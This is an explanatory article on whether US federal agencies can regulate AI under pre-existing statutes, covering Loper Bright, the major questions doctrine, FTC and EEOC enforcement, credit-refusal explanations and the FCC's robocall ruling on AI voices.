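# The Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project on Whether US Agencies Can Regulate AI

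## The Regulatory Transparency Project and the legal limits on agency power

The Regulatory Transparency Project (RTP) was a programme of the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, academics and law students. It published papers, podcasts and recorded panels on the costs and benefits of regulation. Several of its contributors discussed artificial intelligence (AI), and some considered whether a federal agency may regulate it under a statute that Congress passed before the technology existed. No agency has general power over new technologies, so the answer depends on how courts interpret older laws. The Supreme Court has changed the rules for interpreting them more than once since 2022.

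### The programme and its output

According to the Federalist Society's *What is the Regulatory Transparency Project?*, RTP's purpose was to promote "a national conversation about the benefits and costs" of federal, state and local regulation. The society's magazine, *The Federalist Paper* (2025), lists a director, Steven Schaefer, and three other staff in early 2025. In 2026 the society's website used the past tense for RTP, which "was a nonprofit, nonpartisan effort", but the page gave no closing date or explanation.

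Between 2022 and early 2026, the Regulatory Transparency Project (RTP) issued one paper on AI, a survey of proposed rules against algorithmic bias by Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer (November 2022). The rest of its AI work consisted of events and podcasts. RTP's *Emerging Technology* catalogue includes a luncheon on AI and employment law in April 2023, a podcast the next month on a Senate hearing about AI regulation, and an online event in October 2024 on what the next administration should do. Five podcasts followed between February and May 2025, on subjects ranging from state AI laws to the government's own use of AI. RTP's podcast feed also includes a six-part series on small technology firms from autumn 2025 and a review of the year's AI policy dated 13 January 2026.

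A few people did much of this work. Thierer introduces himself in the transcript of the April 2023 panel, *Deep Dive Episode 259* (2023), as head of the Regulatory Transparency Project's emerging technology group and a fellow of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Chilson is a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law hosted the 2025 series. Aram Gavoor, an associate dean at George Washington University Law School who had litigated for the Justice Department, spoke at the 2023 panel and returned for a 2025 podcast on White House policy.

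RTP and the Society "take no position on particular legal or public policy matters", so RTP has no official view on whether agencies may regulate AI. The views expressed by Gavoor, Thierer and others are their own. This policy does not guarantee balanced panels. Schaefer told the 2023 audience that a left-of-centre speaker had accepted an invitation and then withdrawn, which left a panel of practitioners and officials broadly wary of new regulation.

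### Where an agency's power comes from

Congress creates agencies by statute, and an agency may do only what some statute allows, which is called its statutory authority. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) adds general rules on how agencies must act and how courts review them. Agencies now make much of federal law. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,441 agency regulations and 68 acts of Congress for the year. At the April 2023 panel, Gavoor pointed out that no statute governed AI as a subject and described Congress as "sitting in torpor".

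An agency can use its authority through rulemaking or enforcement. In rulemaking, it publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, considers them and issues a final rule that binds everyone in the field from then on. Gavoor estimated that this takes three to six months and that lawsuits would almost certainly follow. That estimate is optimistic for a contested rule. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles that changed one number, took three years and drew 700,000 comments.

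An enforcement action is a case against a particular party for something it has already done. It is quicker than rulemaking and needs no public comment, and Gavoor saw dangers in both features. A company may learn only afterwards that the agency considers its conduct unlawful. Many companies settle rather than go to court, so the agency's reading of the law becomes a kind of precedent that no judge has examined. The Supreme Court limited enforcement in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), holding that defendants facing civil fines from the Securities and Exchange Commission have a right to a jury. The commission can therefore no longer try those cases before its own judges. The Court left lower courts to decide how the ruling affects dozens of other agencies.

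### Chevron and Loper Bright

From 1984 to 2024, courts deferred to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes under a rule named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a dispute over the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question at issue. If it had, the court applied the statute regardless of the agency's view. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even one the judges would not have chosen.

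Deference rested on a presumption that when Congress leaves a gap in a law that an agency administers, it wants the agency to fill it. An agency could even reverse its earlier reading of a law and still receive deference. This freedom was valuable to officials facing a technology that the law's drafters had never imagined.

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge to a fisheries rule, overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the APA directs courts to decide "all relevant questions of law", including what an ambiguous statute means. On this view, every statute has one best reading, the one a court would reach if no agency were involved. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* quotes the opinion: "if it is not the best, it is not permissible."

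Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 case, courts may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, but they are not bound by it. How much weight they give it depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is and how consistent it has been over time. Courts are likely to give the most weight to interpretations that rest on facts within the agency's expertise. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* also remain good law.

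Agencies have the most room to act when a statute gives them discretion. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency, for instance by telling it to set "reasonable" standards. The court must then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them, but the agency still makes the policy choice.

For AI, the Skidmore factors tend to work against the government. An agency that first applies a 1960s law to machine learning in the 2020s cannot show that it has read the law that way since enactment. Mendelson (2024), in *Tossing Sand In The Regulatory Gears*, argues that the Court has strengthened this part of the test, so that being new now puts an interpretation at a disadvantage. A statute that grants the agency real discretion provides a much stronger legal basis, because the court then decides the limits of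 that discretion rather than the policy.

Early results suggest that the change matters in practice. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the government has won about half of its disputes over statutory meaning since Loper Bright, compared with about 70 per cent under Chevron, though the mix of cases may differ between the periods. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Chevron's end alone will matter less than many believe, because Skidmore survives. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented in an immigration case and accused fellow judges of resurrecting Chevron under the name of Skidmore.

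No title or description among RTP's AI items up to January 2026 applies Loper Bright to AI. The consequences for AI follow from the opinion itself, not from RTP's work.

### Major questions and nondelegation

The major questions doctrine addresses a different worry, that an agency will find an enormous power in a vague or little-used provision. The Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) gave the doctrine its name and present form. The case concerned the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. The Clean Air Act let the agency base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency counted a shift from coal to cleaner sources as part of that system. As Mendelson recounts, the Court accepted that the word "system" could have that meaning but still ruled against the agency.

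A court applying the doctrine looks for signs that a case is extraordinary, such as vast economic or political significance, or a novel claim by an agency to have discovered "in a long-extant statute an unheralded power", as the NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, quotes from the case. Once a court decides that it faces a major question, the agency must show "clear congressional authorization", not merely a plausible reading of the text. The Court has used this reasoning to block a national eviction moratorium, a vaccine mandate for 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

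The major questions doctrine's standing became less certain on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Six justices held that a 1977 emergency statute, which lets a president "regulate" importation, does not authorise tariffs, but only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result with the ordinary tools of interpretation and considered the doctrine unnecessary.

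In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), administrative law scholar Ronald Levin concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". Levin observes that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests the case would have come out differently without the doctrine, and that Barrett now describes it as ordinary statutory interpretation. Others read the opinions differently. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counts four separate opinions that embrace the doctrine, each in its own way, and Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, calls its future "far from settled".

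Levin is probably right about the doctrine's strength, but the doctrine seems likely to survive. The principal dissent, by Brett Kavanaugh with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, proposed an exception for foreign affairs, which assumes that the doctrine applies elsewhere. That exception would not help an agency defend a domestic regulation of AI developers. How much the doctrine adds is still unsettled. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, contrasts Barrett, who doubts that judges may block the best reading of a statute ("who are we to get in the way?"), with Gorsuch, who treats the demand for clarity as a constitutional safeguard. If the better reading of a statute, in context, gives an agency the power it claims, the agency would win under Barrett's version but could still lose under Gorsuch's.

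The nondelegation doctrine is a constitutional rule that bars Congress from handing over lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The rule has been dormant for decades, and Caputo notes that the Court declined to revive it in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Litigants still invoke it, however. Dobkin and colleagues describe a pending suit in which Texas trade associations argue that Congress gave the federal workplace safety agency its rulemaking power without any such principle. Together, the two doctrines create a dilemma for a future AI statute, since narrow wording may fail to cover later risks and broad wording may delegate too much. Seanhenry VanDyke raised this dilemma before a Federalist Society audience.

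In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of agencies such as the FTC from dismissal by the president. The decision gave the president more control over these agencies but did not change what their statutes allow them to do.

### Familiar conduct and AI as such

At the April 2023 panel, Gavoor warned that West Virginia v. EPA could stop agencies from "interpreting long-existing statutes in a way that expressly regulates AI". But he said the government kept "plenty of flexibility to apply existing statutes where AI has been used" in circumstances Congress had in mind when it passed them.

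The law forbids employers from rejecting applicants because of their race, whether a manager or a program does the sorting, so an agency needs no new power to bring a case. But if the same agency required every developer of hiring software to register its models and obtain approval before sale, it would be using a statute about discrimination by employers to govern the design and sale of a technology. A court would ask where Congress granted that power, and the agency would have little to cite.

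Gavoor's summary of the doctrine relies heavily on how much time has passed since a statute was enacted. The Court's test also requires great economic or political significance. A modest rule on AI, such as a duty to keep records of automated decisions, might not count as a major question. A court would then look only for the best reading of the statute, and a broad grant of rulemaking power could be enough to support the rule.

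The distinction also favours enforcement actions, the tool that Gavoor trusted less, because agencies usually use them to apply an old law to familiar conduct. These actions bring retroactive judgments and unreviewed settlements, and they can also create duties specific to AI. David Fortney, an employment lawyer on the same panel, described a settlement in which a job board agreed to use AI to screen out discriminatory advertisements. No rulemaking had imposed such a duty on job boards in general.

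Eli Nachmany reached a similar conclusion in June 2023 at a webinar held by the Federalist Society rather than RTP. According to the Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, he expected the executive branch to act on AI whether or not Congress did, and saw a problem in applying "old statutes" to "new problems", a phrase from Jody Freeman and David Spence's 2014 article on environmental law. He said agencies "need to be circumspect" about finding powers over AI in technology statutes, since many were written without AI in mind.

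The case for urgent regulation rests on how much AI may change the economy and daily life, but under Nachmany's argument, the greater that change, the more easily a court can call the question major. In the tariff case, for example, the government told the justices that its tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support agreements worth $15 trillion, and Roberts used those figures as reasons to doubt that Congress had granted the power in passing. He also refused to relax the test for emergencies, writing, "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine."

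### Objections to the doctrines

Mendelson disputes the premise that novelty is suspicious. Legislators often choose a general word because they cannot foresee the problems an agency will meet, and the word "system" in the Clean Air Act may have been such a choice. On this argument, the absence of AI from an old statute proves little, because Congress may have written a law against a type of harm in deliberately broad terms to cover technologies it could not name. Gavoor presented a related argument to the RTP audience on behalf of left-leaning scholars, that people are suffering effects now, Congress is not acting, and the executive has enough discretion under existing laws to cover the gaps. This is a reason to want agencies to have the power, but Mendelson's point about statutory language is stronger in court because it bears on whether they have it.

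Supporters and opponents of limited government also complain that nobody can tell in advance which questions are major. A Cato Institute essay on West Virginia agrees that courts should be wary of new uses for old statutes, but argues that Roberts's opinion gave lower courts little guidance. Richard Revesz, who from 2023 to January 2025 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, and Max Sarinsky, who advised that office, make the same complaint from the other side.

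In *The Anti-Regulatory Movement's Loper Bright Paradox*, Revesz and Sarinsky also object to reading too much into Loper Bright. Their example is the Environmental Protection Agency under President Trump, which treated the case as barring agencies from drawing any new regulatory power from a gap or an unclear phrase in a statute. Loper Bright contains no such rule. It requires courts to use every interpretive tool to find the best reading of a statute, which may be a broad grant of authority. It also binds an agency that wants to do less, because officials who disown a power Congress gave them have misread the statute too.

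This narrower reading is more faithful to the opinion, which expressly recognises delegated discretion. It supports the permissive half of Gavoor's distinction, because a general prohibition does not exempt AI merely by failing to mention it. It gives less support to rules aimed specifically at AI, which still need statutory language that covers the technology, and covers it clearly if the stakes are large enough.

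The hardest cases fall in between, such as a rule requiring employers to test hiring software for bias before they use it, which addresses an old harm but imposes a new duty. If Levin is right about the tariff case, judges will settle a dispute over such a rule by reading the statute closely, but if Mendelson is right, much will depend on whether they choose to describe the duty as new.

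## The FTC, EEOC and CFPB: applying general laws to AI

In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department jointly declared that "existing legal authorities apply" to automated systems just as they do to other practices. They meant general laws on consumer protection, employment and credit. The agencies' power to add new duties to those laws varies widely. Congress gave the CFPB broad power to write rules on credit discrimination, but it requires the FTC to follow a slow rulemaking procedure with extra hurdles. It gave the EEOC no power to write binding rules on what counts as discrimination under its main statute. Since January 2025 all three have also chosen to use their powers less.

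### The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices

The FTC's main consumer protection power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

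Neither test depends on the technology involved. A company can break the law by exaggerating what its AI can do, just as it can by exaggerating what a vitamin pill can do. Samuel Levine, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, said in Axios' *FTC consumer chief fires warning on false AI claims* (2024) that claims about AI "have to be truthful and substantiated". The unfairness test covers more because it doesn't require a false statement. In December 2023 the FTC used it against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. The FTC alleged that these errors were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas, and Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years.

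The FTC had considered going further. In August 2022 it opened a proceeding on what it called commercial surveillance. Its *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security ANPR* (2022) asked whether new rules should govern how companies collect, analyse and sell consumer data. It also asked how common algorithmic discrimination was, how the FTC should assess it, and whether to ban "any system that produces discrimination". The commissioners approved the notice three to two on party lines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Major Changes Ahead for the Digital Economy* (2022).

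Any rule would have had to define particular unfair or deceptive practices and show that they were prevalent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules*, such a rule could have been the first wholly new one of its kind in decades. The FTC under Lina Khan, its chair at the time, never proposed one. In January 2026 Khan's successors ruled out AI rules for the near future. Christopher Mufarrige, who now holds Levine's old post, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related", according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

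The 2022 questions alarmed two RTP contributors, Chilson and Thierer (2022). In *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations*, they warned that federal and state proposals would together let officials "at many different agencies" regulate "the minutiae of computer programs". They pointed out that an algorithm is any set of instructions given to a computer, so rules on algorithms could cover most software. They criticised both Republican bills on social media bias and Democratic bills on discrimination.

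Their main objection was to government approval before release. A machine learning system gets its behaviour from data, so a certificate for the algorithm alone would reveal little about how the finished product treats people. Developers who update their software weekly or daily would have to wait for a regulator to approve each update. They also cited the European Commission's estimate that one requirement of the EU's proposed AI Act, a quality management system, would cost a firm $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain.

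Chilson and Thierer wanted existing law to apply to algorithms. They wrote that injured people could already use tort suits, class actions, contract law and consumer protection law, and that many agencies could recall products. On bias, they wrote that "we already have many layers of anti-discrimination regulations that can address it." Their argument was about policy, and they did not mention *West Virginia v. EPA*, which was decided four months before the paper appeared. They also assumed that existing laws would be enforced, which became less certain after 2025.

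A September 2023 ruling against the CFPB raised a legal objection to the FTC's question about discrimination. The bureau had told its examiners to treat discrimination as an "unfair" practice under a statute whose test closely follows the FTC's. A federal district court in Texas held that whether the bureau had this power was a major question and that Congress had not clearly granted it. The ruling does not bind the FTC, but an FTC rule against every system that produces discrimination would have faced the same argument. The Rite Aid case is easier to defend because it concerned identifiable injuries to shoppers from one company's system.

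### Rytr and the limits of unfairness

The FTC's case against Rytr tested how far Section 5 applies to the maker of a tool that other people might misuse. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant, and one of its features generated product reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving customers the means to deceive the public. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* quotes the FTC's view that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service that generates reviews. The two Republican commissioners dissented.

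On 22 December 2025 the FTC, which by then had only two members, set the settlement aside. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier is liable for other people's deception: when it provides deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive. The complaint against Rytr established none of them. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the FTC had not alleged that anyone published a false one or that Rytr knew of any. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented in 2024 and was chairman by 2025, had argued that the original theory would make manufacturers of pencils, printers and word processors equally liable.

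In *Where the FTC Stands on AI* (DiResta, 2026), a consumer protection lawyer interprets the reversal as a shift toward requiring "actual evidence of consumer harm". That standard would be stricter than the statute, which also covers practices "likely to cause" injury. It also goes further than the order, in which the FTC found that the complaint had not shown even likely injury. After the reversal, the FTC is less willing to infer harm from a tool's possible misuse, but Section 5 still fully applies to AI. The FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that mislead consumers about AI, and cited its case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

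White House policy also played a part in the FTC's decision to set aside the Rytr order. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or remove those that "unduly burden AI innovation". Setting aside the Rytr order was the agency's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

The case also bears on the concern Aram Gavoor raised at RTP's April 2023 panel, that agencies make law through settlements without public participation. The FTC invited public comments on the Rytr settlement, so the complaint about participation is too broad. But no court ruled on whether selling such a tool breaks the law. Three commissioners decided that it did and two later decided that it did not, both times with Rytr's consent. The FTC has therefore given companies with similar products two opposite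 readings of Section 5.

*FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), a law-firm analysis of the FTC's April appearance before a Senate committee, predicted that the agency would enforce "within its existing statutory authority" and leave a general framework on AI and privacy to Congress.

### Hiring software and Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers, employment agencies and unions from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required diplomas and test scores unrelated to the work. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

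The EEOC investigates complaints and can sue private employers. Because it cannot write binding rules on what Title VII prohibits, it relies on guidance, mainly the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. These explain how an employer can validate a test or other selection method by collecting evidence that the method measures or predicts something the job requires.

Keith Sonderling, a Republican EEOC commissioner whom President Trump later nominated as Secretary of Labor, gave the keynote at RTP's April 2023 event. He told the audience that employers could not escape liability by saying a computer had made the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Employers are liable for discriminatory hiring learned by artificial intelligence*. There is "no defense that ChatGPT told me" whom to hire, he told the newspaper. He added that federal agencies lacked the expertise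 to regulate how developers write algorithms.

Sonderling developed the argument on the panel that followed, saying that EEOC investigators would never understand a vendor's proprietary algorithm and did not need to, because they had judged employers by results since the 1960s. Software could even make their work easier, because an automated system can leave a record of its data and criteria, while an investigator who suspects a human manager of bias depends largely on what the manager admits under oath. Sonderling saw no need for a different burden of proof when a computer makes the decision, and believed that only Congress could create one.

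The EEOC had already sued three related tutoring companies in 2022, alleging that they set their hiring software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, which excluded more than 200 applicants. The age discrimination statute prohibits such a rule whether a person or software applies it. The companies settled in 2023.

In May 2023 the EEOC published guidance on AI and disparate impact under Title VII, confirming that the 1978 guidelines could apply to software and that an employer might be liable for a tool a vendor had designed. The agency removed the document from its website in January 2025. The guidance was not binding, so its removal changed no one's legal duties, but employers lost the government's explanation of how the old rules apply to software they buy.

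David Fortney told the Regulatory Transparency Project audience that a task force of about 40 people spent 18 months studying whether employers can satisfy those rules, which is partly a technical question. Its members included lawyers for workers and for employers, psychologists, statisticians and AI vendors. Their answer was "largely yes": most AI hiring tools can be validated under the existing guidelines. Fortney represents employers, but the group's mixed membership makes the finding more credible.

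Sonderling added that some vendors advertise their products as "EEOC certified" based on generic data, but the agency examines how a tool performs for a particular job, in a particular workforce and location. A vendor's general study therefore gives an employer limited protection.

### A hiring tool under old law and new

Suppose an employer's screening software selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The software would need to select 48 women to reach 0.80.

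The rule is a rough guide, and Sonderling noted that neither the EEOC nor judges always use it. If the software had selected 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would be the same, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, the gap is about 2.8 standard deviations, and courts commonly treat a gap of two or three standard deviations as significant.

The employer must then show that the tool is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Employers usually do this with a validation study of the kind Fortney described. If the employer succeeds, the women can still win if they identify an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less impact and the employer refuses to adopt it. These steps are the same for a paper test and a neural network.

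Existing law also restricts how the employer may fix the problem. The 1991 amendments prohibit adjusting test scores by sex or race, so the employer cannot raise the women's scores. Fortney warned that some tools do something similar, suppressing qualified men until the number of women hired reaches a target. He said clients had been pleased with the figures without knowing how the software produced them.

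The government would need a new statute to require every developer to pass an independent bias audit before selling hiring software, because Title VII does not impose that duty and the EEOC has no power to create it by rule. The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made larger companies assess the impact of automated decision systems and file the results with the FTC. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of certain hiring tools. Sonderling recommended that employers test tools voluntarily before use, which would leave them better prepared for an investigation.

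Chilson and Thierer's objection to certification is strong against auditing a tool before it has learned from any data, but weaker against auditing the finished tool on an employer's own applicants, which is close to what Sonderling advised employers to do voluntarily.

A developer may still be liable after a tool is released. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose hiring software many employers use. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The judge rejected another theory, which Fortney had told the RTP audience to watch, that such a vendor is an employment agency. The ruling allows a court to examine harm that a tool has allegedly caused, but it does not give any agency authority over the tool's release.

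### The order against disparate-impact liability

In an executive order on 23 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In September the EEOC instructed its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Under its chair, Andrea Lucas, the agency has shifted its focus to scrutinising employers' training programmes and hiring practices, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating the Shifting Federal Employment Law Landscape*.

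The president's order cannot repeal the 1991 amendments, so the employer still has to justify the hiring tool, with its ratio of 0.67, in court. But the women would have to bring the case themselves, which is difficult because, as the Washington Examiner notes, people often do not know that software has assessed them. An EEOC investigator can demand selection rates for a whole pool of applicants, while a rejected applicant knows only her own result and usually has to sue to learn more. If the employer had set the software to mark women down, the EEOC could still pursue the case as intentional discrimination.

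The order therefore weakens the RTP contributors' argument that existing law is enough. Sonderling's approach was to judge AI by its results, but the EEOC has stopped pursuing cases that rest on results alone. Organisers of a conference session described in Stanford Law School's *Mapping the Landscape* expect disparate impact to become more important as AI makes more decisions, because the rest of discrimination law focuses on intent and formal classification.

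### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which the CFPB enforces, is the clearest example of an old law that directly constrains opaque AI. It requires lenders to give applicants the specific reasons for refusing them credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, has long required more than telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender that cannot explain why its model refused an applicant therefore has a legal problem even if the model does not discriminate.

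In May 2022 the CFPB stated that this duty applies fully to decisions made with complex algorithms, and that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too opaque to explain. Some lenders use a second program to approximate the reasons for a refusal. The bureau warned that these lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy. In September 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the standard form if the real reason is something else, such as a detail of the applicant's spending.

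The legal basis for this position is strong. Congress plainly imposed the duty to give reasons, made no exception for complex technology, and expressly told the bureau to write rules to carry out the act. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it does not depend on guidance.

The legal basis for acting against discriminatory results is weaker. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to amend Regulation B, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Under that reading, a lender whose model refused women more often than men would not violate the act unless the lender intended to discriminate, though it would still owe each woman it refused an accurate explanation. The proposal has a stronger textual argument than a similar change under Title VII would have, because only Title VII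 expressly provides for disparate-impact claims. After *Loper Bright*, courts will decide which reading is best.

Neither Chilson and Thierer's paper nor the April 2023 panel discusses the CFPB. Other groups have made the case for requiring explanations. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Comment Letter on RFI Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) urged the White House science office to treat explainability and human accountability as safeguards that help both businesses and consumers.

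### The case for using existing law more fully

The most ambitious plan for using old statutes came in 2024 from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and Governing for Impact. In *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues made more than 80 recommendations for the White House and for agencies responsible for labour, education, housing and finance, including the CFPB. They argued that Congress was unlikely to act soon and that AI was already affecting decisions about loans and housing. They also noted that the first Trump administration had asked agencies to list their powers over AI, and that only the health department appeared to have answered in detail.

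Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues agree with Chilson and Thierer that existing law covers AI, but they want agencies to update their regulations as well as bring individual cases. Some of those updates could run into the major questions doctrine. They acknowledged that they had not assessed how each proposal would fare in court, and they expected the Supreme Court to limit or end *Chevron* deference, which it did within weeks. A proposal that relies on an express grant of rulemaking power, like the CFPB's over credit, has a much better chance of surviving in court than one that relies on a general word such as "unfair".

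In autumn 2025, RTP hosted Levine, an advocate of vigorous enforcement, on the second episode of its podcast series on small technology firms. The Federalist Society's *Law For Little Tech* introduces the episode with the question of whether the way forward is more regulation or less. At the FTC, Levine had argued that AI companies must follow the same rules as everyone else and that the agency should not trust industry to police itself. HBW Insight's *FTC On AI And Consumer Vulnerabilities* quotes his warning that "one self-regulatory failure is begetting another".

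Sonderling's view of self-regulation is nearly the opposite of Levine's. In an opinion article quoted in *Deregulating AI in HR*, he and a co-author called for "a deregulatory approach" that relies on existing discrimination law and agencies' current resources. Levine and Sonderling would both apply the old statutes to AI, but Sonderling expects companies to audit themselves because they fear liability. That incentive is weaker when the EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate impact, so Levine has the stronger argument as long as private lawsuits are the main threat.

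## The FCC: AI voices, political advertisements and state AI laws

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone companies, broadcasters, cable operators and satellite services, mainly under the Communications Act of 1934. Unlike the FTC, it has no general power over business conduct, so it can act on AI only where communications are involved. Since 2024 it has applied a robocall law to AI-generated voices, proposed labels for AI content in political advertisements, and asked whether it may override state AI laws. Its authority was clearest for robocalls, because the law Congress passed already covered calls that use an "artificial" voice.

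### AI voices and the robocall law

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to receive them. It does not define "artificial". In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the state's primary and "save" their votes for the general election. On 8 February the FCC, which had been studying AI calls since November, released a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how an agency interprets existing law.

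In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC concluded that the 1991 wording covers current AI technologies that generate human voices. It reasoned that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". Its conclusion applied whether the software invented a voice or copied a real person's from a recording. The FCC also refused to exempt systems said to be equivalent to a live agent. In 2020 it had similarly found that having a human operator pick recorded clips to play during a call does not make the recorded voice a live one.

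Callers who use AI voices must therefore follow the older rules. They must say at the start who is responsible for the call. Telemarketers also need written consent and must offer a way to opt out. Twenty-six state attorneys general supported this reading, and no commenter opposed it.

Aram Gavoor told the RTP audience in 2023 that agencies could still take this kind of action. Congress had already regulated calls that use an artificial voice, and the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count. The law's wording also limits the FCC's power. A person who reads a script written by AI is not using an artificial voice, and a law about telephone calls does not let the FCC regulate how developers build voice-cloning software.

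Courts do not have to accept the FCC's reading. For years many treated its interpretations of the robocall law as binding in private lawsuits, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2025, by six votes to three, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. Kennedys' *Post-chevron chaos* explains that a district court must now interpret the statute itself, as courts do under *Loper Bright* in direct challenges to agency action.

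Disputes over text messages show how much this can matter. The FCC had long said that texts count as calls for certain purposes under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). The Ninth Circuit agreed in a case about calls to mobile phones, but relied on the statute's plain language rather than the FCC's view, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026). In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that texts are not "telephone calls" under a different part of the act, which lets people sue over breaches of the do-not-call rules, according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"*.

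The ruling on AI voices is safer from legal challenge than the FCC's position on texts, because "artificial" describes a synthetic voice more naturally than "telephone call" describes a text. In 2023, before the FCC ruled, the Ninth Circuit said in passing that an artificial voice includes one "originated by artificial intelligence". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), a post on a legal blog about the robocall law, also argues that AI callers still need consent after the Supreme Court's decision.

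The FCC may loosen the rule for political callers. On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked it to let callers use AI or recorded voices in noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without prior consent. In *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the FCC noted that the group wanted both an exemption from the statute and a waiver of the FCC's own rule. An agency can often waive its own rules, but it needs authority from Congress to exempt anyone from a statute.

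David McIntosh, the group's president, argued that the FCC should treat political speech at least as well as it already treats calls about package deliveries and doctor's appointments. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

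### Labels for AI in political advertisements

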